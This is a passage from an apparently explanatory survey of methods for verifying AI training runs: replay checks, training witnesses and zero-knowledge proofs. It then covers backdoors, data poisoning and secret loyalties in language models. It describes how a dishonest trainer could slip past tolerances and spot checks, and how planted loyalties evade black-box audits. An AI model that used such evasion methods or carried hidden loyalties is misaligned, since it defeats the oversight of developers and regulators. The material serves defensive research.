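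The second safeguard relies on a model's brief memory of recent batches. Just after training on an example, a model predicts it unusually well, and the effect fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as follows:

memory of an example = average error on held-out examples − error on that example

In an honest transcript, average memorization of a segment's data is highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. The verifier can test this on 1% of the data. Measuring errors takes much less computation than training, so the verifier can test every segment and rerun only those that look suspicious.

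Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on three models from the Pythia family, whose developers had published the exact order of their training data. The effect was clearer in larger models. The new tests added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run, assuming that running a model takes a third as much computation as training it on the same data. This figure does not include rerunning suspicious segments.

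In the GPT-2 experiments, the memory tests detected both invented checkpoints and segments where the prover had skipped a small share of the declared data. They did not detect added data, even when a segment contained 50% more than declared, because the verifier cannot test examples it does not know about. Additions on that scale did show up as unusually large changes in the weights. A modest amount of extra data in a few segments would pass, and Choi and colleagues say that the method cannot yet find copyright violations or backdoors. Missing small additions is a serious gap in an integrity check, since an attacker is more likely to add a little data than to leave much out.

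### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) proposed a system that moves most of the work from the verifier to the prover. The system is intended for machine-learning conferences, where reviewers cannot repeat the training behind every paper. A program runs alongside the training, records every step and occasionally repeats one immediately. The verifier only has to check the finished record, called a witness.

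Before each step, the program records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new optimizer state. Recording full copies would be far too slow, so the program first shrinks each weight matrix W by multiplying it by a fixed, narrow matrix Q of random numbers, and then hashes the product:

sketch of W = hash(W × Q)

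The columns of Q have length one and are at right angles to each other. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights can leave the product unchanged only if it alters many weights in the same row. A prover therefore cannot change just a few weights without changing the sketch, and a wider change is easier to find by checking individual weights at random.

Each record contains a signature and the hash of the previous record, so the records form a chain. The program uses each signing key once and then derives the next key from it, so a trainer who obtained the current key could not use it to rewrite earlier records.

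Once the program has recorded the result of a step, it computes a random number from the record to decide whether to repeat the step. In the main tests, it repeated 1% of steps, and the trainer cannot know in advance which ones it will repeat. Restarting the run until the draw is favourable does not help, because the verifier registers each attempt and treats an abandoned run as a failure. After repeating a step, the program compares the sketch of the weights and the full optimizer state with the recorded ones, and also records one randomly chosen weight. It repeats the step immediately and on the same hardware, which avoids the rounding differences between machines that made a wide tolerance necessary in proof-of-learning.

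The witness also contains a short hash of every fixed-length stretch of tokens in the training data. A verifier can check whether a passage was in the data by hashing it in the same way and searching for a match. A reviewer could use this to find out whether a model had trained on the questions in an exam it later passed. The search finds only exact wording, because a paraphrase has different hashes.

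What the verifier can establish depends on what the trainer publishes. The verifier always needs the starting weights and optimizer state, as well as the final weights. It sees only a hash of the training program, so the training method can stay secret. If the trainer also publishes the data, the verifier can confirm which data the trainer used and which it left out. If the trainer publishes only the weights, the verifier can still check that the test questions were not in the training data. The system supports neither check for a model that people can use only through an interface.

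Liu and Sharma assume that a prover could not hide much undeclared information in the starting weights, because the verifier can inspect them. They make no further claim about what those weights contain. The assumption is reasonable for a run that starts from random numbers. Inspection is a weak safeguard for fine-tuning, because nobody can reliably find a backdoor that way. The verifier would also need evidence about how the starting model was trained.

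#### The attesting program

The whole system depends on the code that signs the records, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the signing code's behaviour, extract the code, or modify it without breaking the chain. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly could replace this assumption but would be slower, so they used obfuscated software, which hides its keys in deliberately scrambled code. This software shares a Python process with the trainer's code, and they describe the protection against interference there as best-effort.

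Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid but false witness. It had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not commission a professional security audit and do not claim that the obfuscation is exhaustively secure. A well-funded developer could study the same software for months, so the agent's failure is weak evidence of security. The system seems good enough for a conference leaderboard, where the stakes are modest, but a regulator or a foreign government would need stronger reasons to trust the program.

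#### Detection and overhead

In the detection tests, Liu and Sharma swapped, added or removed training sequences throughout a run. With 1% of steps repeated, the system rejected almost every run with as much altered data as earlier research had found necessary for effective poisoning. The detection rates closely matched the theory. In the same comparison, Choi and colleagues' statistical method did not reliably detect added sequences. In a separate test on a model with 100 million weights, Liu and Sharma tried to change the model's behaviour while keeping its sketch the same, but the sketch still revealed every change that meaningfully affected the outputs.

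The overhead tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, with 2.02 billion weights divided between two Nvidia H100 GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times the memory. The tests covered 100 million tokens of training, much less than a full run for a model of this size. The witness gets longer as the model and the run grow, but the verifier can check it as it arrives, on a single processor core and without storing all of it. This is a big advantage over proof-of-learning, which requires the verifier to have GPUs and a series of checkpoints.

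### Proof-of-Training-Steps, OVIG and SciCheck

Three other recent methods apply when someone other than the prover can do the replay. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which a supervisor checks a developer's work during training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model and has a committee check the result. SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, is for a scientist whose colleague wants to build on a trained model.

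| Method | Who checks | What the checker receives | Largest model tested | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Steps | One auditor, after each step | Weights before and after the step, the batch and the settings | 1.5 billion weights | As little as a third of the time of a training step |
| OVIG | A committee with an honest majority, after training | The full dataset, the settings, and checkpoints for the sampled intervals | 4 billion weights, of which at most about 1 billion were trained | 14.3% on top of the training |
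| SciCheck | One colleague, after training | The dataset, the settings, statistics for every step, and checkpoints for the sampled segments | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times a full retraining |

Seddik and colleagues save computation by repeating only the update to the model's last layers. The auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer, freezes the earlier layers, runs the training step on the declared batch and compares the resulting last layers with the trainer's. Freezing the earlier layers does little harm over a single step, because the update depends on the weights before the step, which the auditor and trainer share. Over several steps, the trainer's earlier layers change while the auditor's stay fixed, and in tests on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, detection worsened as the number of steps grew.

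They fine-tuned four small language models and poisoned part of a batch to plant a backdoor. For most of the models, the last layer alone showed a clear difference when 10% of the batch was poisoned. The Llama model required 50%, although checking a few more layers helped. These are high proportions for a single batch, and the experiments do not show whether an auditor would notice one poisoned example in a hundred. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer.

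#### Comparing gradients in OVIG

OVIG, by Su and colleagues, allows different hardware and therefore needs a tolerance, which it applies to gradients. The training company commits to its checkpoints on a blockchain, and a random draw then selects some of the intervals between them. Each member of a committee reruns these intervals. At the end of each interval, the member uses the same batch to compute one gradient from the rerun weights and another from the committed weights. The protocol then checks a set of percentiles of the differences between the two gradients, and each must be below a limit. This makes it harder to hide a deviation confined to a small part of the model than checking a single overall distance would.

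To find the limits, Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. For the attack tests, they set the limits at three times the largest differences they found. Even without this margin, the stricter limits rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps when the training settings stayed the same. When they reused limits from one dataset on another, the rate rose to at most 1.1%.

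Su and colleagues also measured how much manipulation different tolerances allow. They simulated a provider who knows the rule and pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the rule allows. On Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, this succeeded for 86% of the chosen answers, both when nobody checked and under a version of Choi and colleagues' memory test. Under a tolerance on the distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning, the success rate rose with the length of the replayed interval, from 0% for a single step to 13% for 100 steps and 100% for 2,000 steps. For an image model it was already 60% at a single step. Under the gradient limits it was 0% at every length for all three models tested. Ordinary performance tests are little help in detecting such manipulations, since the image model's accuracy only fell from 93.14% to 93.06% when ten of them succeeded.

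This is the clearest published evidence that a tolerance should not simply grow with the length of the replay. However, the designers of the winning method produced this evidence, using limits they calibrated themselves. They warn that these limits may not hold after a substantial change to the model, software or hardware, and they do not address attacks on the optimizer state.

Longer intervals save storage. For a modelled run that trained 25 million weights over a million steps, keeping evidence for every step would take 90.6 tebibytes, while keeping it every 2,000 steps would take 46.5 gibibytes. The 14.3% overhead is for a run with these longer intervals, a five-member committee and checks on 5% of the run, and it excludes the initial calibration. Su and colleagues estimate that Srivastava and colleagues' exact replay method would add 4.75 times as much computation in the same setting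 and take over 1,100 times as much storage.

#### The two checks in SciCheck

A SciCheck verifier first trains a complete reference model, so checking takes more computation than retraining. The verifier compares statistics of the gradients at each step with those from the reference run, then reruns a random sample of segments. Nguyen and colleagues found that comparing the statistics detects strong tampering that affects every step, but is almost useless against an invented run that copies genuine statistics. The best detector ranked an invented run as more suspicious than an honest one 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Rerunning segments accounted for nearly all of the useful detection and took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

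A loose tolerance can let a fabricated run pass. Nguyen and colleagues express a segment's error as a fraction of the distance the weights should have moved, so a segment in which the prover did no training has an error of 1. On their image classifier, GPU rounding differences were so large that some tolerances had to be as high as 0.84. In one fabricated run, the prover had done 35 of the 50 steps in the segment drawn for checking and made up the rest. The segment's error was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65, so the run passed.

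The published SciCheck protocol also does not require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, so a prover could submit the record of one run with the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues leave checking for this to a full implementation. OVIG already requires each interval to start from the exact checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the last checkpoint to match the delivered model.

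### Broad and narrow deviations

OVIG's settings for the modelled run show how much the odds of a spot check depend on the breadth of the deviation. A million steps make 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and the committee checks 25 of them. The spot-check formula then gives these chances that the sample includes at least one false interval:

| False intervals out of 500 | Chance that the sample includes one |
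|---|---|
| 250 | more than 99.99% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 1 | 5% |

Training Witnesses repeats each step with a probability of 1%, so its chance of catching a deviation depends on the number of false steps. If every repeat of a false step exposes it, the probability that n false steps all escape is 0.99^n, which is 99% for one step, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300. In a run of a million steps, 300 is 0.03% of the total, so the system can catch much narrower deviations than a fixed sample of 25 intervals can. This requires repeating about 10,000 steps. In their detection tests, Liu and Sharma spread the altered data evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch, so the results do not establish that the system would catch a backdoor planted in a handful of steps.

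Proof-of-Training-Steps avoids the sampling problem if the auditor checks every step. The auditor then spends at least a third as much time as the trainer and has to be present throughout.

Su and colleagues compensate for the low odds of detection by requiring the company to pay a deposit before training starts, which it forfeits if any sampled interval fails. In their model, the deposit must be about $493 if 5% of the run is checked and about $2,436 if 1% is checked, because a company that is less likely to be caught needs more to lose. This should work against a contractor who wants to save on computing costs. It is much less convincing against someone who wants to plant a secret loyalty in a model that a government will use, because success could be worth more than any deposit a contractor would agree to pay.

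### Reinforcement learning and large clusters

Training Witnesses, Proof-of-Training-Steps, OVIG and SciCheck were tested on training with data that existed before the run. Leading models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the scores determine how the weights change. The training data therefore do not exist until the model produces them. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning because the seed has to come from a dataset that is complete in advance. Seddik and colleagues list reinforcement learning, pre-training and larger models among the things they have yet to validate.

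Training Witnesses can in principle record any update that depends only on the weights, the optimizer state and the declared inputs. In reinforcement learning those inputs would include the attempts and their scores, and a verifier would need to know that both were genuine. Liu and Sharma's leaderboard has a similar gap. The witness can cover a test's inputs and outputs, but the leaderboard does not verify the scoring.

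These papers also do not test a frontier training run, which may use thousands of GPUs, sometimes in several data centres. Liu and Sharma divided their largest model between only two. The papers' measurements suggest that the overhead grows steadily with model size, but they do not show how it grows with the number of machines, or how a verifier would combine records from different sites into one chain.

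## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier who repeats part of a training run has to see the data and weights for that part, and many developers will not show these to a regulator, a customer or a foreign government. A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove this obstacle. The prover publishes commitments to its dataset, its starting weights and its final weights, and then proves a statement of this form:

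*There are data and weights that match these commitments, and the declared procedure turns the starting weights into the final ones.*

The verifier learns that the statement is true and nothing else about the data or the weights. An honest prover can always produce a proof that passes, while a dishonest one has only a negligible chance. Most systems also aim for succinct proofs, which are short and quick to check. Allen and colleagues point out that people in the cryptocurrency business often call any succinct proof "ZK", although a succinct proof can still reveal private information. A developer who wants to protect its weights therefore has to confirm that the proof system hides them.

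### From a training step to a proof

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof system for fine-tuning language models, which its developers now call VeriLoRA. The prover first commits to its weights and other hidden numbers. The commitments treat each table of numbers as a polynomial. The prover can later reveal the polynomial's value at one point and prove that it fits the commitment, without revealing the table.

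The prover then expresses the training step as equations in a finite field, a number system that wraps round at a large prime as a clock wraps round at twelve. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, which translates directly into such equations. The verifier does not have to redo the multiplication to check it. A simple method called Freivalds' algorithm shows why. Suppose the prover claims that A × B = C, where

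- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4)
- B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8)
- C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The verifier picks a random vector, say (1, 10). Multiplying it by B gives (65, 87), and multiplying that by A gives (239, 543). Multiplying (1, 10) by C also gives (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 23 instead of 22 in C, multiplying by C would have given (249, 543) and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this check takes about 800 million multiplications, compared with 4.4 trillion for the full product. VeriLoRA uses a related method, the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point. The protocol works on committed matrices that the verifier never sees.

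Some operations are not sums and products, such as the exponentials in softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. For these, the prover proves that every hidden pair of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs. VeriLoRA's tables have 65,536 entries each, too few for the range of numbers in softmax, so the system splits each input into five parts and looks up each part separately.

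The prover must not be able to predict the random numbers when it makes its commitments. VeriLoRA derives them by hashing the commitments and the earlier messages, so the prover can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later. The verifier doesn't need the training data or the computing power used for training.

VeriLoRA's commitments depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard to solve, as do the ECDSA signatures used in hardware attestation. Someone who could solve that problem efficiently could make one commitment fit two different sets of weights.

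### Why training is harder than inference

Proving that a model gave a certain answer requires proving the forward pass, which computes the output from the input. A training step also includes a backward pass, which computes the gradient, and an update of the weights. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two more in the backward pass, and operations such as softmax add further steps that are hard to express as equations. The prover has to prove all this for every step of the run and show that each step starts with the weights produced by the previous one.

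Rounding is another difficulty, because arithmetic in a finite field is exact, while GPUs round their results. Existing systems therefore convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an implied decimal point, and prove a calculation that only approximates the GPU's. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), consider this acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to prove that a particular sequence of GPU operations took place. A developer could avoid the mismatch by training in fixed-point arithmetic, but the model may be slightly worse.

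### Results so far

In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed was the first zero-knowledge proof of training that could handle networks with millions of weights. They designed a special proof for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, and for its gradient. Their system can combine the proofs for different layers and steps without following the order of training.

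*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the reported performance of Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) with that of other systems. Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image model with 10.1 million weights, and 218 seconds for the commitments. Verification takes 0.13 seconds. The comparison also includes a proof that a developer trained a model with only 41,000 weights under differential privacy. That proof took 100 hours, and the verifier had to stay online throughout.

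VeriLoRA reaches models with 13 billion weights by proving a cheaper kind of training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights W alone and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

new W = W + B × A

If W is 5,000 by 5,000 and the narrow matrices have a width of 8, the training adjusts 80,000 numbers instead of the 25 million that ordinary fine-tuning would adjust. Liao and colleagues adapt only one type of matrix in each layer, but they prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. On a single Nvidia A100 GPU, proving one step with a batch of one example took from 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights to 249 seconds for OPT-13B, which has 13 billion. Verification took less than 4 seconds.

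*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also uses LoRA and reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. The system folds the proofs for all the steps into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. It also ties the run to a manifest that lists the data sources, the preprocessing, the licences and the quota for each source. A publisher could use this to check that a developer had kept to the agreed quota for the publisher's material. Fixed-point arithmetic and other approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3%.

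A million steps at these speeds would take a very long time.

| System | What the prover trains | Proving time per step | Proving time for a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | An image model with 10.1 million weights | 882 s | 28 years |
| VeriLoRA | Small matrices added to a model with 13 billion weights | 249 s | 8 years |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Small added matrices of width 8 or 16 | 17–31 s | 6 to 12 months |

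At 250 seconds per step, VeriLoRA would take 7.9 years to prove a million training steps. This excludes the commitments, which took another 554 seconds for OPT-13B. If the prover had to remake all of them at every step, the total would be about 25 years. More GPUs could shorten this time but would not reduce the total computation. Fine-tuning runs are often much shorter than a million steps, and a run of 1,000 steps would take VeriLoRA about three days without the commitments. These systems are therefore much closer to practical use for small fine-tuning jobs than for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

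### Proving a result without the run

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every backward pass of a large language model with current techniques, so they prove a property of the finished checkpoint instead. The prover commits to the weights, the verifier then chooses some test texts, and the prover shows what score the committed weights achieve on them. Because the texts are chosen after the commitment, the prover cannot tune the model to them. The score could measure general language ability, or how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests.

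This takes one forward pass, however long the training lasted. Proving takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and verification takes less than half a second. Liang and colleagues obtained these times by benchmarking separate operations on synthetic numbers and adding up the results, not by timing a complete proof for a real model.

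The paper's "proof of training" is best understood as a confidential test of a committed model's performance. A prover could train on any data and still pass if the model scored well enough, so the proof does not establish the claim about how the model was trained. Liang and colleagues accept this and warn against reading such a proof as a general guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

### A proposal for frontier training

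Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the pre-training of the largest models, including GPU rounding, without proving every operation. Their design combines a committed specification, observations of network traffic, a running record and sampled challenges.

#### The committed specification

Before training, the prover publishes a single hash:

commitment = H(H(architecture) || data root || initial-weight root)

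H is a hash function, || joins values end to end, and the two roots come from Merkle trees over the dataset and the starting weights. "Architecture" here means a file that describes one complete training step. It lists the operations in each layer, the numerical precision, the order of additions, the way the GPUs exchange data, the batch size and the random seeds. The verifier sees only the file's hash, but can still infer the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

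A published hash does not show that the prover's machines follow the specification. The verifier therefore picks random examples from the committed dataset. The prover must run one full training step on them and prove that the step followed the specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the genesis proof.

#### Network observations and the running record

A prover that produced all the evidence itself could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened. To prevent this, the verifier installs passive taps on the cables between the machines in the cluster. The taps hash the traffic as it passes. Since the specification fixes every calculation, it also determines what the machines should send each other. A cluster without taps could use network cards that attest to their own software, which would be quicker to deploy but give weaker protection against an attacker who tampers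 with the cards.

Meanwhile, the prover hashes six sets of intermediate results in each layer at every step and links the hashes into a chain. For a model with 405 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 405B, it hashes about 35 gigabytes per step. The prover also keeps recent copies of the weights so that it can answer questions about them. A hundred copies would take up 81 terabytes, a modest amount for a cluster that can train such a model. Sampling from the whole run afterwards would require the prover to keep every copy or be able to reconstruct it exactly from saved checkpoints.

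#### Sampled challenges

Before training, the verifier commits to a secret random seed. Once the training record is complete, the verifier signs it and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and individual numbers to check. The commitment prevents the verifier from changing the sample to target something it suspects.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues illustrate a challenge with a network of two layers on two machines. The verifier asks about one number that the first layer produced. The prover repeats the calculation on its own GPUs and supplies the relevant inputs and weights to a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which can prove that it ran a given program correctly. The program checks that

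- the inputs, the weights and the result match the hashes in the record
- multiplying and adding in the declared order, with the GPU's rounding, gives the recorded result
- a public table gives the correct value for the next operation, ReLU
- the same value appears at the expected place in the message that the tap hashed.

The zkVM encodes the rounding rules as equations, an estimated 90 for each multiplication and addition. Freivalds' algorithm cannot help here, because A × (B × r) and C × r add numbers in different orders, and rounding can make a correct result fail the check. The program therefore recalculates a sample of 4,605 numbers from each large matrix. If 1% of the numbers are false, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. If only 0.1% are false, the sample has to be ten times as large to get the same odds.

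The prover can also commit in advance to limits on the run, such as a maximum amount of computation. Each proof updates a running total and shows that it is still below the limit. This would suit rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation, such as the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Some evasions are easy to catch. A prover that trained on ten times as much data as it declared would have a 99% chance of failing at least one of two random checks of its inputs, and extra training steps would show up in the tap's count of exchanges between machines.

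### What the proposal would cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the prover's overhead would be about 2 to 10% for a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a budget of $100 million. Nobody has built the whole system, so the overhead has not been measured.

Making the training deterministic accounts for the largest part of the overhead. In tests on a Llama model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 GPUs, it added 1.6% when the training texts were 2,048 tokens long and 8.2% when they were 8,192. The tests did not use tensor parallelism, which splits single matrix multiplications between the GPUs in one machine and is common in large runs. With tensor parallelism, the available deterministic settings reduced the communication bandwidth for large messages by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to avoid most of this loss with custom software. They allow 0.5 to 1.5%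 for hashing, which is a target for an optimised program, while their current approach adds 1.6 to 3.3%.

The cost of the proofs depends on how many challenges the verifier makes. The paper suggests this plan for a run of 100,000 steps:

| Challenge | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
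| Six layers in a row, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| One full training step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The total is $326,000, or about 0.33% of the training budget. These prices are based on each GPU proving a million equations per second, a rate that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic.

The plan is cheap because it leaves nearly all of the run unproved. With 1,000 sampled steps, the chance of missing a prover that falsified 1% of the steps is about 4 in 100,000. However, by the paper's estimate, 500 to 1,000 random challenges would cost $7 million to $14 million in the general worst case, which could more than double the overhead. Even with 1,000 sampled steps, a prover that falsified just one step out of 100,000 would escape 99% of the time, the same weakness that spot checks have in ordinary replay.

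### The 500,000-fold estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000 times the training itself. That figure describes systems that prove the whole calculation. A newer estimate of 2 to 10% is much lower because it covers the prover's extra work during training and only a small sample of proofs.

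At the proposal's price of $14,000 per step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, even though each proof checks only a sample of the numbers in its step. Proving every number would require roughly 100,000 times as many equations, bringing the total to over a million times the budget, which is worse than the older estimate. The saving therefore comes almost entirely from sampling, and a verifier who needs proof of every operation should still expect an overhead closer to the older figure.

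### Open problems and exclusions

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which no one has done in zero knowledge for a full language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is only a million weights. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The "is possible" in the paper's title is therefore a forecast, and the 36-month estimate depends on several research groups making progress at the same time.

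The traffic on the cables is also hard to match to the numbers in the record, because the software that moves data between GPUs has no stable public format. Hardware faults complicate the check too, because a single fault looks the same as deliberate tampering. A run of this size takes around 10 million GPU-hours, in which chips may silently corrupt a result 100 to 1,000 times. An honest prover could therefore fail a challenge, and a dishonest one could claim that its changes were faults.

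The design also leaves out several parts of frontier training:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** These send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and the model makes that choice as it runs. The record would have to include every choice. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are models of this type.
- **Reinforcement learning.** As with replay, the model's attempts and their scores would need checking too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics and programming.
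- **Training in several data centres.** Different parties may control the links between sites, and the verifier would have to combine observations from all of them.
- **Traffic inside a machine.** The taps cover only the cables between machines. GPUs in the same machine exchange data over internal links, and current GPU security features offer neither the interface nor the speed to hash that traffic continuously.

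Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues regard all four as additions to the design. They start with pre-training dense models, which use all their weights for every token, because this is the simplest case and every later stage of training builds on a pre-trained model. They acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are becoming more important at the frontier, so a proof of concept for dense pre-training would cover only part of how a developer makes a leading model.

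## Hidden behaviour that a correct training record can miss

As the DeepSeek R1 case illustrates, a model with a correct training record can still have a backdoor or a secret loyalty. The harmful data may come from an outsider, as in that case, or from a dataset that the developer declared without knowing what was in it. An earlier model may also have generated some of the data and passed on a disposition through them. To find hidden behaviour, a verifier has to examine the contents of the data or the finished model.

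### From bias to secret loyalty

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places hidden behaviour on two scales. One is how widely the behaviour activates, from only conversations that contain a particular password to every conversation. The other is how much the model decides for itself, from producing one fixed output to taking any action that would help its principal (the party whose interests it serves).

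| Behaviour | When it appears | What the model does | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic bias | Whenever a topic comes up | Slants its answers | Exists, and standard evaluations can usually find it |
| Backdoor | When the input contains a trigger | Gives a response that the attacker chose in advance | Exists in many research models and at least one released model |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Under a few specific conditions | Favours one principal | Exists in research models with up to 32 billion weights |
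| Broad secret loyalty | Whenever the model sees an opportunity | Whatever it judges would help the principal | Nobody has published a working example |

Many backdoor detection tools may miss the behaviour in the last row. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that these tools search for a fixed link between a trigger and a response. With a broad loyalty, the attacker chooses only a goal and the model works out when and how to pursue it, so there may be no such link to find.

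A model can also favour someone even when no attacker has tampered with it. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended.

### How little data it takes

The best-known measurement comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The planted behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase, was mild.

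The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably at any size with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. That model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

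In its summary of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Later work gives less reason to expect that harmful behaviour is an exception. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmful backdoor planted in pre-training survived clean later training, grew stronger with model size and did not show up in capability tests.

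A loyalty probably takes more data to train than a backdoor, because the model has to learn whom to favour and in which situations. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared the two in the same model. A simple backdoor worked every time after about 900 examples, while the loyalty appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations after training on 60,000 conversations. The larger dataset helps the defender, since 60,000 suspicious conversations are easier to notice than 250 documents.

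### Monitoring the dataset

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether another model could pick out the poisoned examples. They mixed the examples into ordinary conversations at three concentrations and drew 100 conversations at random from each mix. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to rate each conversation from 1 (no concern) to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
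|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger regard this kind of monitoring as a primary line of defence because a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation. That seems fair for this sort of fine-tuning file, but the samples are tiny, and the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations.

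Pre-training data are a much harder case. Each sample in the table contained two false alarms. At that rate, a corpus of 100 million documents would produce about 2 million false alarms, and an investigator would have to separate these from the poisoned documents, of which there would be at most 250. The main difficulty is recognising a poisoned document, rather than reading enough of the corpus to come across one. By the spot-check formula, a random 1% of the documents has a 92% chance of including at least one of the 250.

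Some harmful data look innocent to any reader. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes experiments by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on another model's answers acquired its preference for the United Kingdom, even though the researchers had filtered out every explicit reference to the country. A judge that knew exactly how the attack worked could not stop it, and neither could rewording every example. The researchers could not say what in the data carried the preference. Preferring a country is very different from planning to serve its government, and nobody has shown that a full loyalty can spread in this way.

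A reliable record of the training data remains useful even when a monitor misses something. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that companies track all training data in a tamper-proof way, so that nobody can secretly add data and auditors can return to the files after training. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects it. A commitment to the dataset adds to this advantage because the attacker cannot remove the evidence later, and an auditor can search the same files again when better tools exist.

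### Questioning the model

An auditor can also look for hidden behaviour by questioning the finished model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) describes an auditing game in which one group trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model through an interface, failed.

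Published accounts differ on how well direct questioning worked in that game. Lamerton and Roger put its success rate at 0% under realistic conditions, while *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls the results mixed.

#### The study of narrow secret loyalties

In their own study, from May 2026, Lamerton and Roger concentrated on auditors in the position of the fourth team. They fine-tuned three Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to be loyal to a particular politician. They trained each model to encourage users with extreme views to act on them when this would help the politician, and otherwise to behave like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

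Lamerton and Roger then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty:

- asking about it directly
- writing the start of a confession and letting the model continue
- doing the same in a space that the model might treat as private notes
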